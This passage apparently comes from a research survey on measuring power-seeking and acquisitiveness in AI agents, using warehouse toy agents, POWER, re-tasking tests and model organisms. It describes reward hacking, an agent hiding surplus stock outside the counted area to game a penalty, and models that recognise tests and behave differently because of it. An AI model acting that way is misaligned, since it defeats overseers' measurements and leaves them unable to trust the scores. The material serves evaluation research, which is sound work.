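Song and colleagues built an estimator for text, EELMA, that needs only logs. Measures of human power are further from large-scale use. Heitzig and Potham compute their measure exactly, by working backwards from the end of the game, and leave estimates for larger environments to a follow-up paper.

### Giving a language-model agent new goals

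Language models can be tested more directly because they accept a new goal as an instruction. A tester can save the environment after the agent has finished its task, start an agent there with a different goal, and see whether it succeeds. Comparing success with and without the holdings gives an estimate of what the holdings make possible. This resembles the future-task method, except that the tester actually runs the future tasks and so doesn't need a value function.

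The procedure could go as follows.

1. Run the agent under test and save everything in its environment, such as files, balances, permissions and stock.
2. Make a copy in which the holdings in question are missing. Alternatively, use the environment that the best available task policy leaves behind.
3. Write a varied list of new goals, preferably before looking at what the agent holds.
4. For each goal, start a fresh agent in each copy, with the same instructions and an accurate inventory, and let a program check the result.
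5. Subtract the success rate without the holdings from the rate with them.

In the warehouse, with the four end states as goals, a fully competent agent would show the same difference as reachability, 0.5. An agent that works out how to trade only half the time would achieve two of the four goals on average with ten crates, and the difference would shrink to 0.25. It is therefore better to use the same capable model for every run, rather than each agent under test, so that the score depends on the holdings and not on which agent uses them. Refusing some goals would also lower the score, so the tester should count refusals separately from failures.

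Estimating the difference takes a manageable number of runs. If the holdings turn failure into success for a quarter of all goals and never do the reverse, about 290 pairs of runs would estimate the difference to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, and about 72 pairs would estimate it to within 0.1. These figures assume a new goal for each pair. Running 29 pairs on each of ten goals would give a precise estimate for those ten goals but a poor one for goals in general.

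The score now depends heavily on the list of goals. Ten spare crates will look very powerful if most of the goals need machines, and useless if none do. The tester should publish the list with the score and report results for each type of goal. Saving the state is also difficult in practice. A virtual machine is easy to copy, but an email the agent has sent or an account with an outside company is not, so these need simulated counterparts.

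As with POWER, a tester still needs to measure how much task reward the agent loses from the same removal to see whether the original task justified the holdings.

### Using ratings in place of values

Running hundreds of agents for every saved state may be too slow if the tester wants a score at each step. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replace the action values with arbitrary scoring functions:

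$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

Here a₀ is a cautious default action, and each q_i can be anything that returns a number, such as a smaller language model's rating of how safe an action looks. Overman and Bayati say they depart from the original method because it needs optimal values for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to set the weight λ, and gives no guarantee about how often bad outcomes occur.

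The amount of work depends only on the number of ratings. In a test on 300 software problems, ten raters each judged three candidate solutions per problem, which makes 9,000 ratings. In a 100-step playthrough of a MACHIAVELLI game, five raters each judged about five actions per step, which makes about 2,500 ratings.

The system raises λ after a bad outcome and lowers it after a good one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. On the software problems, targets of 5 and 10 percent gave rates of 5.0 and 9.7 percent. This is useful for controlling an agent but is little evidence of the quality of the ratings, because the guarantee holds for any raters, however poor, as long as the default action is harmless and every other action gets a penalty above zero. With poor raters, the system has to be more cautious.

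To adapt the idea to acquisitiveness, a tester could describe each agent's situation to raters and ask how easily someone in that position could buy a machine, move money elsewhere or grant themselves further access. The tester should record rises and falls separately, as with attainable utility. Noise also accumulates across raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten raters whose ratings each have a random error of 0.1 would produce a total penalty of about 1.1 for an action that changes nothing.

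The larger problem is that a rating has no fixed meaning. A POWER value of 0.75 is an average over stated goals, whereas a rating of 0.75 might reflect a long inventory or an alarming file name. Ratings are therefore best for choosing which saved states to use for re-tasking runs, which take more compute.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Inputs | Cost | Usable scale | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
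| Surplus holdings | Log, list of resources, estimate of need | One pass through the log | Any environment with reliable logs | Wrong estimate of need |
| Reachability of all states | Full model of the environment | One problem per state | Up to about a million states | Counting states that don't matter |
| Reachability of chosen states | Model or recorded runs, list of destinations | One problem per destination, or one goal-conditioned network | Millions of states exactly, more with a network | Missing destinations, poor estimates for distant ones |
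| Attainable utility | A few auxiliary goals, baseline | One problem or network per goal | Billions of states, as in SafeLife | Goals that miss the gain, noise that counts as change |
| POWER | Distribution of goals, model or learned values | 738 exact solutions for an error of 0.05 | Millions of states exactly | Choice of distribution, learned errors that vary with familiarity |
| Empowerment | Simulator, list of relevant variables | Exponential in the horizon, or a billion training steps in Crafter | Games such as Crafter | Undiscovered skills, trivial changes |
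| Counterfactual value of holdings | Saved states, task reward | Often a few hundred pairs of runs | Any environment the tester can copy | Rare events, unfamiliar situations |
| Re-tasking | Saved states, list of new goals, capable agent | Roughly 70 to 300 pairs of runs | Any environment the tester can copy | Choice of goals, failures by the agent |
| Ratings | Descriptions of states, questions, raters | One call per rater and state | Anything a rater can read | Ratings that don't track what an agent could do |

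## Checking the scores on agents whose behaviour is known

Before scoring an unknown agent, a tester can score agents whose rules are known and check whether the scores rank them correctly. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, explains that a test is valid when the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. In a hand-written agent, a tester can change acquisitiveness by itself by changing one number and then watch the score, which nobody can do in a trained network.

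### Four reference agents

Four rules are enough for the warehouse. Each specifies how many crates to buy when demand is unknown and how many to buy when customers announce in advance that they want 10.

- The *fixed buyer* always buys 10.
- The *prudent agent* buys 12 when demand is unknown and 10 after the announcement.
- The *hoarder* buys 20 in both cases.
- The *mistaken agent* wrongly believes that demand may reach 20, so it buys 20 when demand is unknown and 10 after the announcement.

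The tester should write down the expected order before computing anything. The hoarder should appear acquisitive in both cases, and the fixed buyer and the prudent agent in neither. The mistaken agent's score should fall, because it has eight surplus crates while demand is unknown and none after the announcement.

In each cell below, the first figure is for unknown demand and the second is for demand announced as 10.

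| Score | Fixed buyer | Prudent agent | Hoarder | Mistaken agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates bought | 10 → 10 | 12 → 10 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 10 |
| Expected profit (coins) | 37.5 → 40 | 38 → 40 | 30 → 30 | 30 → 40 |
| Surplus over expected demand | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 0 |
| Stock minus the best stock | −2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 8 → 0 |
| Share of end states reachable | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.69 → 0.25 |
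| Attainable utility (earlier example goal) | 2.7 → 2.7 | 2.7 → 2.7 | 5.4 → 5.4 | 5.4 → 2.7 |
| POWER | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.73 → 0.50 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1.44 → 1.58 | 1.44 → 0 |
| Revenue lost if two crates vanish | 7.5 → 10 | 2.5 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 10 |

Telling the hoarder from the mistaken agent depends much more on the situation in which they are scored than on the measure used. While demand is unknown, both agents buy the same number of crates, so they pass through the same states with the same probabilities. Any score that averages a quantity m over those states is therefore the same for both, whether m measures holdings or options. After the announcement, every measure in the table singles out the hoarder.

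The response ratio from the previous section (the change in an agent's stock divided by the change in the best stock) is 1 for the prudent agent and 5 for the mistaken one. It is 0 for both the fixed buyer and the hoarder because neither changes its order, so a tester has to read the ratio together with the excess.

An announcement of 10 also matches the amount the fixed buyer always buys. If customers announce 12, it still buys 10 and gives up 8 coins of profit, so announcing several levels of demand is better than announcing one.

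None of these agents has a good reason to hold a lot, so even a score that simply rises with the number of leftover crates passes the check. The tester should run the agents again in the two-round version, where the prudent agent also fills the building. Raw POWER fails the check in that version, while excess over the best stock passes.

### Reference agents made from language models

Nobody can write a language model's rule directly, so researchers train or prompt a model to have a known trait and call the result a *model organism*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses such organisms on a problem much like that of the hoarder and the mistaken agent. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that seeks a high score from an automated grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers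 intend. The researchers changed each model's beliefs about the grader by training it on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, then checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

The method was tested on three model organisms, each trained to please a different authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The first version failed because behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, the organism trained to please the leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership must want it too.

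Højmark and colleagues then gave two authorities opposite preferences, trained a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped, and compared the copies. On short Python tasks, this version of the test identified the right authority for all three organisms. Without the organisms, it would have been easy to mistake the first version's results for a finding about real models.

On the other three sets of tasks, the improved version did not show the user-pleasing organism favouring users over the grader. The researchers blame the organism, which their separate checks had found to be the least robustly trained of the three. That is plausible, but a tester who blames the reference agent whenever a score fails to match its known behaviour will never discover that the score is wrong. It is safer to check each organism by another method, and discard the weak ones, before computing the score.

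A similar method could work for a language-model warehouse agent that distrusts announcements. The tester would train one copy on documents in which demand sometimes reaches 20, and another on documents in which it never exceeds 12. The mistaken agent's two copies should place orders that differ by eight crates, while the hoarder's should order the same amount. The tester would also have to confirm that the copies use what they learned, because an agent that ignores the documents would look just like the hoarder. Højmark and colleagues found that models seldom recalled the documents in some environments.

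Prompting is an easier way to make reference agents. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed twelve models to show each of four tendencies at seven strengths, then estimated the strength from the models' answers. The correlation between instructed and estimated strength was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. The lowest correlation was 0.12, for one model on introversion, which could mean either that the model didn't follow the prompts or that the measure didn't detect the change.

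How an organism acquired its trait can also affect the result. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, hid 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. A score that detects one hoarder might therefore miss another that was trained differently, so it helps to build hoarders in more than one way. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that an organism should remain about as capable as the model it came from. Otherwise a score may be detecting damage from the training instead of the trait.

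A useful score may still fail some checks. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a rubric for emotional-support conversations on synthetic organisms in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, and 13 of their 16 predictions held. Reporting such a figure gives readers some idea of how often the score goes wrong.

### Weak ability that resembles hoarding or restraint

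An agent that can't manage stock may buy far too much or far too little without any settled tendency to do either. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four language models ran an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as port congestion, and had to explain their orders in writing each week. Each model named 84 to 88 percent of the problems, usually within a week. Even so, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 scored worse on average than a simple restocking rule that ignored every warning sign.

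In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted only two weeks. It ordered 80 more units when 117 were already in transit and demand was about 20 a week. A surplus count would flag this as hoarding. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks but chose not to order because 104 units were on their way, even though it had diagnosed the port congestion that was holding them up. Someone looking only at its orders might have credited it with restraint.

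DeepSeek-V4-Pro did accumulate a surplus, and the surplus did have a cost. But this is poor evidence that the model would accumulate things in general, because it was overreacting to a genuine problem.

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, models kept making ordering errors even when they were given the formula for the best order. The errors also depended on the shape of demand. In the low-margin case, GPT-4o (now an old model) ordered about 94 units too many when every level of demand was equally likely, but only 4 too many when demand followed a skewed, lognormal distribution. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) also reports that language models often hold too much under symmetric demand and underestimate the risk of running out under skewed demand. A tester who tried only one kind of demand could therefore conclude that a model holds far too much or that it doesn't, depending on which kind they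 chose.

Inability can also make an agent look restrained. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises purely behavioural measures of goal-directedness on similar grounds. If a goal is out of reach, wandering at random can look the same as pursuing it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) responds by measuring how far a model uses abilities that it has already demonstrated. For acquisitiveness, this suggests two preliminary tests. The agent should be able to buy 12 crates when told to maximise profit and given the odds, and to buy 20 when told to fill the building. If it fails the profit test, a surplus may be an error in calculation. If it can't fill the building on request, a small stock isn't evidence of restraint. (The positive control in the SysAdmin benchmark resembles the second test, though its purpose was to check the judge.)

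Easy tasks help too. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote simple questions so that wrong answers would reflect a tendency more than a lack of skill.

The instructions may prompt the behaviour. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed videotapes of the chimpanzee Nim, he found that trainers had unknowingly cued him to make the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to use control conditions and to state the dull explanation they are trying to rule out. In the warehouse, a phrase such as "keep plenty in stock" could be enough to make the agent hold 20 crates. A control prompt would contain the same figures but leave out that phrase.

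### Goals, states and a common scale

POWER depends on the chosen goals and states, so the hoarder's average lead over the prudent agent ranges from about 0.015 in the simulator with nine parking bays to 0.44 with goals that are hard to satisfy. A threshold chosen under one set of assumptions would be useless under another.

One remedy is to put each score on a scale where the prudent agent is 0 and the hoarder is 1. Deb and Krishnan similarly place each model between a simple restocking rule and a much stronger policy. Suppose an unknown agent buys 17 crates, which always leaves enough for exactly one machine.

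| Measure | Hoarder's lead over the prudent agent | Agent that buys 17, on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| Excess crates | 8 | 0.63 |
| Reachability of end states | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1.44 | 0.70 |
| POWER, uniform goals | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| POWER, easy-to-please goals | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| POWER, hard-to-please goals | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| POWER, uniform goals, nine bays | 0.015 | 0.62 |

Most of the results now lie between 0.57 and 0.73, including the one from the simulator with nine bays. The exception is the result for easy-to-please goals, where a second machine adds nothing and the 17-crate agent looks as acquisitive as the hoarder. The scale doesn't reduce noise, however. When the hoarder's POWER is only 0.015 higher than the prudent agent's, an error of 0.01 in a POWER estimate would move an agent's score two thirds of the way from prudent to hoarder.

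### Unfamiliar situations and recognised tests

The announcement separates the hoarder from the mistaken agent only if both agents can use it. A mistaken agent that never saw announcements in training may ignore them and keep buying 20, like the hoarder. Including some days with announcements in training avoids this. If that is no longer possible, the tester can at least check whether the agent changes its orders in response to announcements, for example by announcing a demand of 25 in a larger building.

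Language models present the opposite difficulty, because they may understand an announcement well enough to recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues found that some models, including GPT-5.5, recognised a choice between the user and the grader as a test and sided with the user for that reason. This is one reason the researchers instilled beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. An agent that stocks crates sensibly could still collect access rights it doesn't need, and a warehouse test would not detect this.

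Testers can measure how well a score generalises by using it to predict behaviour in other tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted which questions models would answer correctly on benchmarks they had not used to fit the predictor. Adding information about tendencies to information about abilities produced a small but statistically significant improvement, averaging 0.019 on a standard accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Testers of acquisitiveness could similarly use an agent's orders for crates to predict how much computing time it reserves in a different job.

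### How many runs

Claiming that a training method produces acquisitive agents requires many training runs, because agents trained the same way can turn out very differently. Testing one finished agent requires only the run that produced it, but many test rounds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 may be too few for heavily skewed results. *Position* (2024), on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that one common type of confidence interval was unreliable with fewer than 100 runs for each algorithm and environment.

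Acquisitiveness could well be skewed across training runs. Suppose a training method produces the prudent agent nine times in ten and the hoarder once in ten. Five runs would include no hoarder 59 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one would require 29 runs. The average excess would be 0.8 crates, although no agent has that excess. More runs would narrow the confidence interval around the average, but the interval still wouldn't show that some agents hold eight crates too many.

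*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends *tolerance intervals* when individual behaviour matters. These intervals estimate the range containing a given share of agents. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises reporting worst cases and tail averages for safety-critical tasks. A safety team would want the average excess among the worst tenth of agents, which is 8 here.

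### Reporting a result

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 percent included evidence that they measured what they were meant to. If an unknown warehouse agent turned out to behave like the hoarder, a short report could be sufficient.

| Item | Entry |
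|---|---|
| Need | 12 crates, from the newsvendor rule with the stated prices and demand |
| Baseline | The best task policy, which doesn't know demand when it buys |
| Excess | 8 crates in every round |
| Goals and states | Independent uniform rewards on four end states |
| Gain in POWER | 0.23, with a 95 percent interval of ±0.007 over 100 rounds |
| Other goals | Gain of 0.25 if easy to please, 0.44 if hard to please |
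| Performance given up | 8 of 38 coins |
| Ability | Buys 12 when told to maximise profit and given the odds |
| Interventions | Buys 20 when demand is announced as 8, 10 or 12 |
| Scope | One agent from one training run, tested in one warehouse |

The baseline entry should state what the baseline policy knows. A policy that could see demand in advance would buy exactly what customers wanted, an average of 10 crates, and earn 40 coins. Compared with that policy, even the prudent agent appears to hold two crates too many and waste 2 coins. Deb and Krishnan therefore gave their reference policy only the observations the models received, though it also knew the simulator's exact probabilities, which the models did not.

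An agent that buys 12 units when told to maximise profit but 20 when told only to run the warehouse can evidently work out the right stock, so something other than a lack of ability must explain the excess.

Keeping these entries separate is better than averaging them into one index, because an average can hide a large change in one of them. Huang and colleagues found that the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average over all nine of their dimensions fell by only 0.32.

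### Scores used as training signals

Once designers train an agent to lower its acquisitiveness score, a low score is no longer independent evidence that the agent has stopped accumulating. Suppose they penalise the hoarder for any surplus on days when demand is announced. The smallest change that avoids the penalty is to buy 10 on those days and 20 on all others, which is what the mistaken agent does. A tester who then ran the announcement test would wrongly blame the remaining surplus on a bad forecast.

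Penalising surplus on every day might teach the agent to buy 12, as intended. It might instead teach the agent to get the same score of zero by paying the supplier to keep eight crates in the supplier's own yard, where the count doesn't include them.

A check that plays no part in training can still lose its value if it resembles the training signal. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. They also tracked a score of how lawyerly the answers looked, which used the same three features but didn't affect training. That score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1 while accuracy fell from 50 to 7 percent. The model's answers had grown to fill the length limit, which usually left no room for the yes or no. A second check tested whether citations had a plausible form. It passed every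 case name extracted from the trained model's answers on the test set, so it couldn't show whether the cases existed.

Designers who want to train on a score should therefore keep a second check, one that works differently, out of training. If the penalty uses a count of crates, testers could give a fresh agent new goals in the saved environment, including the supplier's yard, and see what it can achieve. Choosing among finished agents by their scores causes a milder form of the same problem. If 20 agents are equally acquisitive and the tester picks the one with the lowest measured score, that score will be too low by about 1.9 standard errors on average. Scoring the chosen agent again on new rounds removes this error.
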